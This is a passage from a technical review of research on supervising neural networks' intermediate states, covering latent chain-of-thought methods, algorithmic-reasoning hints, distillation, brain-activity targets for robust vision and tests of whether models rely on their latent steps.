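| Llama 8B | 39.5 | – | – | 61.1 | 64.1 | – | 71.7 |

SIM-CoT adds eight or nine points to Coconut, whose latent steps have no targets. It adds between 0.6 and 3.4 points to CODI, which already learns from a teacher that writes out the steps. The SIM-CoT paper's introduction reports a gain of 4.3 points over CODI on GPT-2, but its results table shows 0.6. Coconut alone scores about five points higher in that paper than the similar staged method did in Chen and colleagues' study, so it is safer to compare methods within a study than across studies.

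Supervising with a larger decoder can lower accuracy. Wei and colleagues tested the one-billion-parameter model with decoders of different sizes, keeping the written steps as targets. A decoder of the same size raised accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, but a three-billion-parameter decoder lowered it to 50.4% and an eight-billion-parameter one to 50.0%. They suspect a mismatch between the two models' internal representations. A larger decoder may also be more able to work out the text on its own, which is the weakness noted earlier.

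In the larger models, SIM-CoT still scores below written steps, by 9.2 points at three billion parameters and 7.6 at eight billion. LOTUS nearly matches written steps at three billion, even when the training solutions are full sentences. In that setting it scores 68.1% against 68.4% for written steps and reasons in about a seventh of the time.

To isolate the effect of the targets, Fan and colleagues retrained the three-billion-parameter looped model with different supervision but the same architecture. Trained only on answers, with no loss on its latent states, it got 63.3%. Adding CODI's single-position match gave 64.4%, and a target token for every latent state gave 70.0%. The step targets added 6.7 points, and the small effect of CODI's match is more evidence that the content of the supervision matters. But even the answer-only looped model beat CODI with SIM-CoT, which got 62.3%. Answer-only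 training does rather well here but fails badly for GPT-2's latent steps, so the benefit of intermediate targets depends on the architecture as well as the task.

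## Does it extend performance beyond the training range?

Supervising intermediate states sometimes helps a network handle larger inputs or more steps than it was trained on, but it is unreliable on its own. In several comparisons, networks trained only on answers did as well or better. The clearest successes came from methods that also restrict what information the network can carry from one step to the next. In one recent experiment with a large reported gain, nearly all of the gain came from a change in how the network encodes positions.

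### Larger versions of textbook problems

The longest record of results comes from CLRS, the benchmark of textbook algorithms whose hints give the algorithm's state at each step. Networks usually train on problems with up to 16 elements and are tested on problems with 64. In 2022, Mahdavi and colleagues compared three graph networks with and without hints. Hints lowered all three networks' average scores across the 30 algorithms, from 60.0% to 51.0%, from 57.0% to 52.3% and from 49.5% to 44.7%. For the first network, hints helped on only eight algorithms.

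Some of the difficulty comes from how the inputs are labelled, not from the number of steps. CLRS labels elements with evenly spaced positions between 0 and 1. One of the team's networks had learned depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs but failed on 16 nodes taken from the first quarter of a 64-node graph, where the labels run only from 0 to 0.25. Hints from ordinary 16-node problems don't expose a network to such labels.

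*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a better way to use hints. A step of an algorithm often depends on only a small part of the input. Bubble sort, for example, starts by comparing the first two numbers, so it swaps them in both [2, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 5, 3], but not in [2, 5, 1, 3]. The paper's method, Hint-ReLIC, pairs each training input with a larger one on which the next step is the same. It replaces the usual hint-prediction loss with one that trains the network to represent the matching parts of the two inputs similarly. The larger inputs have at most one element more than the largest training example, so training still includes nothing close to the test size.

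By contrast, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) dropped hint targets but kept the extra computation that hints involve. For sorting and a few other tasks, they added the contrastive loss described earlier, which pairs inputs that share a trajectory. They also removed position labels wherever the answer doesn't depend on them. The scores below are percentages on 64-element problems.

| Task | Hints as targets | No hints | Hint-ReLIC | Improved no-hint model |
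|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 68.5 | 95.2 | 98.7 |
| Binary search | 74.6 | 93.2 | 89.7 | 87.1 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 57.6 | 76.8 | 66.4 |
| Articulation points | 88.9 | 82.0 | 98.5 | 94.6 |
| Floyd–Warshall shortest paths | 46.5 | 40.8 | 72.2 | 42.2 |
| Average of the 17 shared tasks | 78.9 | 83.2 | 93.0 | 91.0 |

Using hints as plain targets was worse than ignoring them on 12 of the 17 tasks. Hint-ReLIC beat the plain no-hint model on 15, but it beat the improved one on only 10, and its average lead shrank to two points. (The lead is 3.5 points if sorting counts once. It appears four times in the average, under four algorithms, and the improved model uses the same network for all of them.)

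Hints seem to provide useful information, especially for Floyd–Warshall. But much of the benefit probably comes from telling the network which inputs to treat alike, and for sorting, a person can supply that information without writing out a trajectory. The Hint-ReLIC experiments don't separate this benefit from any benefit from the trajectories themselves, because their no-hint model didn't get the extra inputs.

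Newer networks have beaten these scores. In *FloydNet*, Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) report an average of 96.6% over all 30 algorithms. Their network keeps a vector for every ordered pair of elements and updates the vector for (i, k) by combining those for (i, j) and (j, k) for every j at once. In the configurations they tried, removing hints improved performance on most tasks, and the no-hint models generally did better as problems grew to 256 elements.

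### Why an algorithm's own steps can be a bad target

A graph network updates every element at every step, so it could sort a list in one step by counting, for each number, how many others are smaller. Insertion sort places the numbers one by one, so a loss on its intermediate states penalises the network for finishing early.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova saw this difference on lists of 64 numbers. Without hints, the network had nearly all of its final answer in place after the first few steps, while with hints it filled in the answer more gradually and in an order closer to the algorithm's.

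A network can also improve its answers while barely learning to predict its hints. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* tracks the two losses of the standard CLRS model over 1,000 training updates on lists of 16 numbers. The answer loss fell quickly while the hint loss barely moved. Applying the output decoder at step 4 gave a fully sorted list for 32 of 64 inputs, although insertion sort needed at least 14 steps on all of them. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained for up to 10,000 updates, so the hint predictions might have improved with more training. But if a network never learns its hints, comparing it with a no-hint network provides little evidence about whether following the algorithm helps, because neither network follows it.

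### How small errors add up

Even a network that follows the right procedure can fail on long problems. Suppose it makes a mistake at each step with probability h, independently of the other steps, and never recovers. The chance that it is still right after K steps is

(1 − h)^K

With a per-step error rate of h = 0.02, the probability of being correct is 0.90 after 5 steps, 0.78 after 12 and 0.36 after 50. The network looks accurate on short training problems, but it would need an error rate of about 0.002 to be right 90% of the time after 50 steps.

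Teacher forcing can produce exactly this behaviour, because the network never trains on its own mistakes. Now suppose it could repair a wrong state with probability r at each step. The share of runs in the correct state, p, would then follow

p(t+1) = (1 − h) × p(t) + r × (1 − p(t))

which levels off at r / (r + h). With h = 0.02 and r = 0.1, that is 0.83, however long the problem. Halving the error rate without any recovery gives only 0.61 after 50 steps. Recovery is possible only if the network can still get at the information it lost, for example by rereading the input.

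### Rounding the state at every step

Another remedy is to stop small errors from carrying over to the next step. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) restrict the network to a finite set of predefined states and train it on the algorithm's transitions between them. Their models got perfect test scores on several algorithms, whether they learned them separately or together. The design also let them prove that the learned algorithms are correct on any test data.

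*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* applies the idea to sorting. Each element has one of six roles, such as "the number now being inserted", stored as four bits. After every step, the network converts each element's hidden vector back to four bits, so a small error in the vector disappears unless it flips a bit. The model was trained with teacher forcing, only on lists of 16 numbers. Using its own predictions, it correctly sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers.

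That is more impressive than it looks from the lengths alone, because this version makes one comparison per step. A randomly ordered list of 128 takes roughly 4,200 steps, compared with about 70 for a list of 16. To have a 99% chance of completing 4,200 steps without a mistake, the network would need an error rate below about one in 400,000 per step, so it must have learned the transition rule almost exactly.

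The model has one extra node that collects information from the whole list, and a separate loss trains this node to represent whether the current insertion has finished. Without that loss, the model sorted 0% of lists, even at length 16, although it still had targets for every element's role and value. This is the best evidence in the CLRS line of work that the right intermediate target can determine whether a network generalises. But the researchers also built much of their knowledge of insertion sort into the model. They connected each element only to its neighbours, chose the six roles and gave the network the result of every comparison, so it is unclear how much was left to learn.

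### Fitting every hint and still failing

Matching the whole reference trajectory in training doesn't guarantee success beyond the training range. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained networks on breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node. The hint at each step is the set of nodes reached so far. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes and were at most eight hops deep.

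All 23 runs of their main model were perfect on mazes up to 403 hops deep. Six failed on long chains of densely connected clusters, although they reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs. One of the six followed the search exactly until step 16, but by step 17 it had marked every node as reached.

The researchers traced the failures to an input that gives each node's number of neighbours, which breadth-first search doesn't need. Nodes in the dense clusters have more neighbours than almost any in training, and these values pushed the hidden state away from its normal range until the readout fired too early. This differs from the gradual decay of (1 − h)^K. Removing the input, holding it at a typical value or adding 200 dense graphs to the training data each eliminated the failures. Resetting the hidden state every four steps while keeping the set of reached nodes eliminated them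 in five of the six cases.

The hint loss controlled the hidden state only for a few steps on inputs like those in training. Removing the unnecessary input also raised accuracy on ordinary random graphs of 800 nodes from 58% to 100%, with the same hints. The experiment had no version trained only on answers, so it can't show how much the hints contributed to the perfect results on mazes.

### ORION: state supervision or position encoding?

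Gokul and Meher tested a transformer on two tasks with known intermediate states. In Folding, the model works out which cells of a folded sheet a punch goes through. In GridShift, it tracks labels as a grid's rows and columns shift. They trained the models on up to four operations and tested them on up to eight.

The researchers varied both ORION (their loss on the intermediate states) and how the model encodes positions in the text. Absolute encoding gives each position its own vector, so positions beyond the longest training program get no useful training. Rotary encoding takes the vectors that attention compares and rotates each by an angle proportional to its position, so the comparison depends on how far apart two items are. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers.

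| Test | Neither | ORION only | Rotary only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding, more operations | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.651 | 0.667 |
| Folding, larger sheet | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.191 | 0.196 |
| Folding, both changes | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| GridShift, more operations | 0.093 | 0.063 | 0.575 | 0.598 |
| GridShift, larger grid | 0.314 | 0.306 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| GridShift, both changes | 0.045 | 0.038 | 0.224 | 0.225 |

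According to the paper's abstract, ORION recovers performance on longer programs, reaching 66.7%. That is the Folding score with both supervision and rotary encoding. Rotary encoding alone reaches 65.1%, so supervision adds 1.6 points. On GridShift, it adds 2.3. With absolute encoding, supervision adds half a point on Folding and lowers the score on GridShift. Neither change enables the model to solve larger sheets or grids, probably because it never trained on the token that gives the new size.

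Gokul and Meher also say in the abstract that negative controls confirm the need for exact state targets. In these controls, they gave the model random, shuffled or otherwise damaged targets, or trained it longer without any. All five controls used absolute encoding, but the main comparison is with ORION using rotary encoding, so the difference mostly reflects the encoding.

The most important control scrambles the coordinates of the correct state, which keeps the information but destroys its layout. On longer programs it averaged 5.2% over the two tasks, compared with about 4.5% for ORION with the same encoding. Gokul and Meher acknowledge in an appendix that this control matches ORION, which they had called "a clean, preregistered way to lose". I would be cautious about this result, because every model with absolute encoding did so badly that any benefit from useful targets would have been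 hard to detect.

The best evidence for ORION comes from a larger model. With rotary encoding and a reduced training budget, supervision added nothing at 3.5 million parameters, 0.4 points at 11 million and 8.2 points at 26 million, where it helped in all five runs. Pretraining with ORION on one task also helped the model adapt to the other, by 8.5 points in one direction and 3.5 in the reverse. These gains deserve a follow-up, but computing the targets and their gradients nearly tripled the training time, and no control trained the rotary model for longer without supervision.

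Before training, Gokul and Meher registered the hypothesis that supervision would help by separating the execution of the program from the writing of the answer, and by compressing the execution into fewer dimensions. Instead, the main measure of effective dimension rose from 10.4 to 14.3, and the supervised and unsupervised models' representations stayed very similar at every layer. Removing the eight directions that best revealed the state did no more damage than removing eight random ones. Editing the hidden state towards that of a different program never produced the other program's answer in 200 attempts, though the editing method may have caused the failure.

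Supervision did make the trajectory smoother. The hidden state moved 0.44 units per step with both ORION and rotary encoding, compared with 1.18 for the baseline. But smoothness can't be what made these models generalise, because the hidden state moved only 0.45 units with ORION alone, which failed on longer programs, and 1.36 with rotary encoding alone, which did well.

In a separate set of shorter training runs on Folding, the model with both changes scored 0.854 on five folds, 0.634 on six, 0.221 on seven and 0.067 on eight. If the error rate per fold were constant, a score of 0.854 on five folds would imply about 0.78 on eight, so the error rate rose as programs got longer. Rotary encoding alone scored 0.835, 0.602, 0.180 and 0.086, so adding supervision improved accuracy slightly on five to seven folds but didn't prevent the decline.

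### Moving the failure point

Supervising written steps can have a similar effect. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) trained small transformers to read a list of numbers and report, after each one, whether all the numbers so far are positive. For 4, 9, −2, 7, the correct states are true, true, false, false. They trained some models to write only these states, and others to first write a trace that put the previous state, the next number and the new state side by side for every step.

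Training lists had up to 40 numbers and test lists up to 100. The models that wrote traces stayed accurate on longer lists, but their accuracy also eventually collapsed. Barman and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that finitely many examples never determine a single rule.

The comparison is narrower than it sounds, because the models without traces also had the running state as a target at every position. The trace mostly adds a convenient layout, with everything needed for the next update written close together. Position encoding may again explain part of the collapse. With its trace, a list of 40 numbers takes about 365 tokens and a list of 100 takes about 900, so the longest tests used many positions the models had never trained on.

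Training on full solutions doesn't guarantee generalisation on puzzles either. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) describes models trained on every intermediate state of puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested on sizes 8 to 10. Their success depended heavily on the puzzle's structure rather than the model's size.

Barman and colleagues also tried supervising hidden states directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to add numbers of up to 20 digits. One version had extra number features in its input and extra losses that trained its hidden states to represent things like digit columns and carries. Another had no such losses but used a position encoding that marks each digit's column.

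| Training | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hidden-state losses and number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Column position encoding | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Just past the training range, both versions did far better than ordinary training. Further out, the position encoding held up better, even though it supplies no information about carries. The first version changed the input as well as the losses, so its gain isn't due to supervision alone.

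The same combination of losses and features made the last digit of the sum much easier to decode from the hidden states of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, raising a simple readout's accuracy from 12.7% to 84.8%. But the model's own accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer than any in training rose only from 0.0% to 0.1%.

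## Does copying the activity of another network or a brain help?

Training a network to copy the internal activity of a system that already does the task often helps, but it usually adds only a few points of accuracy over copying that system's outputs. Resistance to altered images is the benefit that depends most clearly on what the network copies. The approach is appealing because it doesn't need a list of correct intermediate states, which nobody has for tasks like recognising a cat. But the reference trajectory then includes everything the other system does, whether or not it is useful.

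### Copying a hidden layer

In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network, usually by copying its output probabilities, which contain more information than the right answer alone. Suppose a teacher scores an image 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for lorry. These scores give probabilities of 95%, 5% and 0.2%. Dividing the scores by 3 first gives 67%, 24% and 9%, which shows the student more clearly that this cat looks more like a dog than a lorry.

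Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, had the student copy a hidden layer as well. Their students were deeper than the teacher but narrower, so the two hidden states had different lengths. They added a small learned map r from the student's state to the teacher's:

L_hint = ½ ‖h_teacher − r(h_student)‖²

Suppose the teacher's state has three entries, and the third is always the sum of the first two. A student with two entries, a and b, can match it perfectly through the linear map r(a, b) = (a, b, a + b). If the third entry varied independently, no linear map could recover all three entries from two numbers, and the student would lose some of the teacher's information.

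Romero and colleagues trained the student in two stages. Its lower half first learned from the hint loss alone. They then dropped that loss and trained the whole student on the correct labels and the teacher's softened outputs. The hint therefore only set the lower half's starting weights for the second stage, and nothing kept the student's hidden states close to the teacher's after that.

On handwritten digits, the same student misclassified 1.9% of test images when trained on labels alone, 0.65% when it also copied the teacher's outputs, and 0.51% when the hint was added. On the 10,000 test images, that means copying outputs removed about 125 errors and the hint removed another 14. Hints helped very deep students more. Under a fixed computing budget, training on labels failed beyond five layers and copying outputs failed beyond seven, but training with hints still worked at 13. Later designs,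 such as residual connections, made deep networks much easier to train, so this benefit matters less now.

Romero and colleagues also tried class labels as the target for the student's middle layer, and the student failed to learn. With labels at every layer, a form of deep supervision, it reached 88.2% accuracy on small colour photographs, compared with 91.6% with hints. This suggests that the teacher's hidden state was a better target than the label, although the student trained with hints also learned from the teacher's outputs. They ran no control with hints from an untrained teacher.

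### Which of the teacher's circuits survive?

A student network that copies only its teacher's outputs may not produce them in the same way. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2. The student started with weights from every other GPT-2 layer, then learned from text and from GPT-2's outputs. The researchers looked for two *circuits*, groups of components that together produce a particular behaviour.

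One circuit completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the park. John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8% of the time and the student only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. No part of the student had taken over the job of the heads that copy the right name in GPT-2. (An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text.)

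The other circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The student kept most of this ability, with 87.3% accuracy against the teacher's 94.0%. A head in its layer 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as an important head in GPT-2's layer 9, with a correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student moved the mechanism to a new layer. But both heads have index 1 in their layers, and the student started with layers copied from GPT-2, so it may have inherited the head.

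The models' overall similarity gave little indication that the circuit had been lost. When the researchers matched layers by relative depth, the two models scored 0.92 on average on *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. CKA measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, and changes in scale or rotation don't affect it. When each state is a single number, CKA equals the squared correlation. If the student's states for three inputs are 1, 2 and 3, a teacher with states 10, 20 and 30 gives a CKA of 1, while a teacher with states 10, 30 and 20 gives 0.25.

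Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, used CKA as a training target for individual heads:

L = L_answer + λ Σ (1 − CKA(student head, teacher head)), summed over pairs of heads

The teacher was an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the students had one or three billion parameters. The team chose two tasks with known circuits. Entity tracking requires the model to keep track of which object is in which box, and theory of mind requires it to work out what a character believes. To pair the heads, the team removed each one in turn and matched student and teacher heads whose removal had similar effects on accuracy. The table gives accuracy for the three-billion-parameter student.

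| Training | Entity tracking | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 58% |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 78% | 63% |
| Teacher's output probabilities, all weights | 78% | 63% |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 77% | 62% |
| Same, plus matching whole layers | 79% | 63% |
| Same, plus matching paired heads | 82% | 65% |
| Same, plus matching randomly paired heads | 63% | 49% |
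| The teacher itself | 85% | 76% |

Compared with training the same heads on answers alone, matching paired heads added five points on entity tracking and three on theory of mind. Matching whole layers added two and one, respectively. Random pairing made the student worse than before training, so that comparison mainly shows that bad targets do harm. Whole-layer matching is a fairer test of whether choosing the right heads matters, and paired heads beat it by three points on entity tracking and two on theory of mind.

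The pairing method only compares how much each head matters, and two heads can matter equally while doing different jobs. The method also requires a known circuit in the teacher and a weak version of the ability in the student, so it can't be used for most of what people want from distillation.

### Recurrent networks that copy activity

Researchers who model the brain often want a recurrent network that performs a task and also has realistic internal activity. The full-FORCE method, from DePasquale, Cueva and colleagues (2018), in *full-FORCE*, uses a separate loss for each. It doesn't start from brain recordings. A second network with fixed random connections receives the correct output, f(t), as an extra input, and its activity becomes the target. The two losses are

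C_internal = average of |J r(t) − (J_D r_D(t) + u f(t))|²

C_output = average of (w · r(t) − f(t))²

Here r and r_D are the activities of the trained and random networks, J and J_D are their internal connections, and u feeds the correct output into the random network. The internal loss trains J so that the trained network learns to generate internally the signals that the random network receives from outside. The output loss trains only the output weights w. In the combined loss described earlier, the answer also directly affects the hidden states.

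On a task that required producing a repeating wave whose frequency changes, full-FORCE worked reliably with 200 units, while an older method that trains only the output weights needed 400. DePasquale and colleagues credit the improvement to training all the internal connections, which makes the network more stable. The target activity comes from a network with random connections, so this gain doesn't depend on copying a system that had already learned the task.

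The random network improved much more when it received another signal, which the researchers also call a hint. In one task, the network received two pulses and then had to wait as long as the gap between them. It was right on 4% of trials without a hint, and on 91% with a hint that rose steadily during the gap and fell at the same rate afterwards.

Another task was to compare the sizes of two pulses up to a second apart. A hint that held the size of the first pulse raised accuracy from 71% to 95%. At delays of up to two seconds, the network trained with the hint still scored 94%, while the one trained without it scored 53%, close to chance, which is a clear out-of-distribution gain. But a person designed the hints to contain exactly what the task requires, so they are closer to an algorithm's intermediate states than to copied activity.

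Salatiello and Giese (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Learning of Performance and Intrinsic Population Dynamics*, replaced the designed hints with the activity of units in another network. That network, a simulated motor cortex of 500 units, produced muscle signals for reaching in 90 directions. They trained on 45 of these directions and tested on the 45 in between.

Recording from five units, or 1%, was enough to lower the error on new directions and make the trained network's activity more like the simulation's. Recording from more units lowered the error only slightly further and did not clearly increase the similarity. Five may have been enough because all 90 reaches in this simple simulation began from blends of four starting states, and a real cortex could easily need more.

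The test was also easy, because every new direction was only four degrees from a training direction. The simulated muscle signals were weighted sums of the same units' activity, so the hints contained components of the right answer. Without a control that used scrambled activity, we can't tell how much any set of extra signals would have helped.

Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2023), in *Trial matching*, fitted a network to recordings from mice that licked for water after feeling a touch on a whisker. Each of its 1,500 units corresponded to one neuron recorded in one of 28 sessions. The available recordings and computer memory determined the number of units, so it is not an estimate of the minimum needed.

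One loss matched each neuron's average activity. A second loss paired simulated trials with similar recorded ones and compared their jaw movements and the activity of whole brain areas. In an artificial test, an area responded on some trials but not others, and only networks trained with the second loss reproduced this. The goal was to imitate the mice, including their mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show that copying improves performance. A good fit also doesn't establish that the network works the way the brain does.

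### Training vision networks on brain recordings

Adversarial attacks are tiny, deliberate changes to an image's pixels that can make a network misclassify it even when people can't see the difference. Ordinary noise and blur also affect networks more than they affect people. Several groups have therefore trained image classifiers to match brain activity as well as predict the correct label, with both losses shaping some of the same layers.

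In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) used recordings of 458 neurons from two macaques' V1, the first visual area of the cortex. They trained a network to predict these neurons' responses, then used its predictions as targets for a classifier on every image in the classification dataset. The predictions didn't have the variation found between repeated recordings. The classifier trained only on clean images, but it was more accurate than an ordinary one on 9 of 14 kinds of distortion. The gains were mostly on noise, blur and digital effects, with none on weather effects such as fog.

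The team also tried targets from a classifier trained on distorted images. They fitted a readout from its hidden layer to the V1 recordings and used the readout's predicted responses to clean images as the targets. A new network trained on these targets was in most cases nearly as robust as the original classifier, even though it saw no distorted images in training. Robustness can therefore pass from one network to another through activity on clean images.

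Later visual areas seem to be better sources of activity to copy than V1. Dapello and colleagues reported in 2022 that matching a network to recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, improved its resistance to attacks and its agreement with human behaviour. *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024) used human brain scans to train separate networks on successive visual areas. With this approach, resistance to attacks increases from early areas to later ones, according to a follow-up by Shao, Ren and colleagues, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026).

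The size of the effect varies. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, measured the smallest pixel change needed to fool each network into a chosen wrong answer. With pixel values from 0 to 255, training one network to match mouse V1 activity raised the average from 1.3 to 3.1, and training another to match monkey V1 activity raised it from 1.9 to 2.6. Both networks were slightly less accurate on clean images.

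### Do the targets have to come from a brain?

An added loss can help even when its target is meaningless, because it limits how closely the network can fit quirks in the training data. This effect is called regularisation. To test for it, researchers shuffle the brain recordings so that each image is paired with the response to a different image.

Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, found that matching a small network to recordings from monkey V1 raised its accuracy on 100 image categories from 47.4% to 52.3%. Shuffled recordings came within 0.4 points of that, so at least 4.5 of the 4.9 points gained didn't depend on which response went with which image. Random numbers did almost as well. In a larger network, ResNet-50, real recordings raised accuracy by only about half a point.

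The network's mistakes also became slightly more sensible. The categories form 20 broader groups, and the share of images assigned to the right group rose from 59% to 64.5%. Much of this rise came from the network getting more exact categories right, but among its mistakes alone, the share in the right group also rose, from about 22% to 26%. This only loosely measures whether the errors are human-like, because nobody compared them with people's mistakes.

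The robustness gains depend more on the real recordings. Safarani and colleagues found no benefit from shuffled responses. Shao and colleagues report that networks trained on real brain scans consistently resist attacks better than those trained on shuffled scans or random noise. Pirlot and colleagues also found an advantage for real recordings under moderate attacks, but they used a one-step attack, a type that Li and colleagues consider too weak for judging robustness.

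Shuffling is an imperfect control because it makes the target almost impossible to predict from the image. Learning a shuffled target may even interfere with classification, as Pirlot and colleagues suspect happened in some of their tests. Shuffling can show that a network needs targets that fit the images, but not that those targets have to come from a brain. A fairer control would use a target that is unrelated to brains but as easy to predict as the brain data.

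Blurring images gives some of the benefit without brain data. Li and colleagues found that networks matched to mouse V1 relied more on coarse features and less on fine detail. An ordinary network that blurred every image before classifying it also became more robust.

But a preference for coarse features probably doesn't fully explain the robustness of brain-trained networks. Shao and colleagues found that these networks relied more on both very coarse features and a band of medium detail that people use to recognise objects. Reliance on the medium band had a correlation of 0.98 with robustness, but altering training images to make ordinary networks rely on that band reduced their robustness. Encouraging reliance on coarse features improved robustness only slightly, even though it changed the networks' preferences far more than brain training had. This doesn't contradict the blurring result,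 because blurring an image before classification also removes some of the attack.

Shao and colleagues think the benefit comes from how the brain groups images. They cite earlier work in which copying only the coarse structure of human responses reproduced the pattern of robustness gains. If they are right, a network needs to learn only roughly which images the brain treats as alike, without most of the recorded detail.

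Robust networks don't have to resemble brains, either. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine networks made robust by training on adversarial images were no more similar to two later areas of macaque visual cortex than ordinary networks were.

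## Does it make a network use its intermediate states?

Supervising a network's intermediate states can make it rely on them more, but the effect depends heavily on the kind of target and the task. In the most direct test so far, extra targets tripled a small model's response to changes in the required reasoning, but the model still didn't respond to most of them.

The evidence comes from latent reasoning models, most with 124 million or one billion parameters. Researchers have mainly used grade-school word problems from GSM8K and logic puzzles with made-up words from ProsQA. A ProsQA puzzle might state, among irrelevant facts, that Eva is a zumpus, every zumpus is a jompus, every jompus is a terpus and every terpus is a gerpus, and then ask whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. The answer is gerpus, and a guess would be right half the time.

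### Removing or corrupting the latent steps

Cui and colleagues compared four of the training methods described earlier. Coconut and CODI give the latent steps no targets of their own, while CoLaR and SIM-CoT give them targets. The researchers added SIM-CoT to CODI.

The simplest test made the models answer after fewer latent steps or none. On ProsQA, removing every latent step barely affected Coconut, CODI or SIM-CoT, while CoLaR fell to about 50%, which is chance level. On word problems, the same change reduced CoLaR to nearly zero, but CODI still got around 30% right with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. That is about what the same Llama model scores when trained without any steps, so CODI's latent steps seem to add roughly 25 points.

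In a second test, they added random noise to the latent vector after the latent steps finished and before the model answered. In GPT-2, the noise had a length of about 100 × √768, or 2,800, which is more than 100 times the typical latent vector's length of 24. The table shows accuracy for the Llama models.

| Method | Word problems | With noise | ProsQA | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
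| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| Written steps | 61.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

The most useful comparison is between CODI and SIM-CoT, because SIM-CoT is CODI with step targets added. On word problems, the targets left normal accuracy unchanged but cut accuracy under noise from 27.5% to 10.1%, which suggests that the model relied more on its latent steps. On ProsQA, the targets made almost no difference. With GPT-2, the pattern on word problems nearly disappears. Under noise, Coconut kept 11% of its normal accuracy, CoLaR 15%, SIM-CoT 17% and CODI 20%.

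Cui and colleagues conclude that strong supervision reduces shortcuts. But they class both SIM-CoT and CoLaR as strongly supervised, and on ProsQA only CoLaR depends on its latent steps, so strength can't be the whole explanation. Another plausible reason is that CoLaR learns to answer while reading the correct compressed steps, much as an ordinary model learns to answer after reading a written solution, which makes using those steps the easiest way to lower the loss. SIM-CoT's targets instead go through a separate decoder, and the model can answer straight from the question.

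Nor is CoLaR's dependence obviously a good thing. Its 25.2% on word problems is slightly worse than a Llama model that answers immediately.

### The choice of replacement

The noise test doesn't always tell us much about a model's reasoning, as the bottom row of the table shows. A model that lost its reasoning but still answered the question would get about half of the ProsQA puzzles right. The model with written steps got 0.4%, so the noise must have stopped it from producing a sensible answer at all.

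Milder replacements can give quite different results. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) tests a model that can switch into latent reasoning, using problems where it did so and answered correctly. The paper reports that setting the latent state to zero cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, while replacing it with random numbers of the same overall size lowered accuracy by only 9.5 points and skipping the step lowered it by 19.0. Those figures would fit a sample of just 21 problems, in which case the last two results differ by two problems. Even so, zeroing lowered accuracy far more than noise did, probably because a vector of zeros is very different from what the model normally receives.

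A large drop in accuracy after zeroing a state is therefore weak evidence that the state held useful information. If accuracy doesn't drop when the state is replaced with something uninformative, that is stronger evidence that the model wasn't relying on information in the state. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four models that reason about images in latent steps, and each kept roughly the same accuracy under at least one replacement that carried no information about the problem.

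Swapping in latent steps from another question avoids most of this difficulty, because the replacement is a typical input for the model. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, did this with four models of seven or eight billion parameters on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. With the Llama 3 model, swapping written steps lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%, while swapping Coconut's latent steps left it at 61%. With the other three models, swapping written steps lowered accuracy by 38 to 50 points, and swapping latent steps lowered it by at most 3.4. However, Zhang and colleagues had trained the models' latent reasoning on logic puzzles, so it's not very surprising that the latent steps contributed little to exam questions, many of which mainly test knowledge.

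### What does the dependence cost?

Hao and colleagues suggested that a Coconut latent step can hold several candidate paths, so the model can explore them in parallel before it commits to one. Training each latent step to closely match a single written solution could remove this advantage.

To measure this, Cui and colleagues sampled 100 final answers to each word problem and counted the distinct ones. They trained their version of Coconut on a modified schedule that kept mixing in examples from earlier stages.

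| Method | Distinct answers, GPT-2 | Distinct answers, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, modified | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| CODI | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| SIM-CoT | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| CoLaR | 3.2 | 7.6 |

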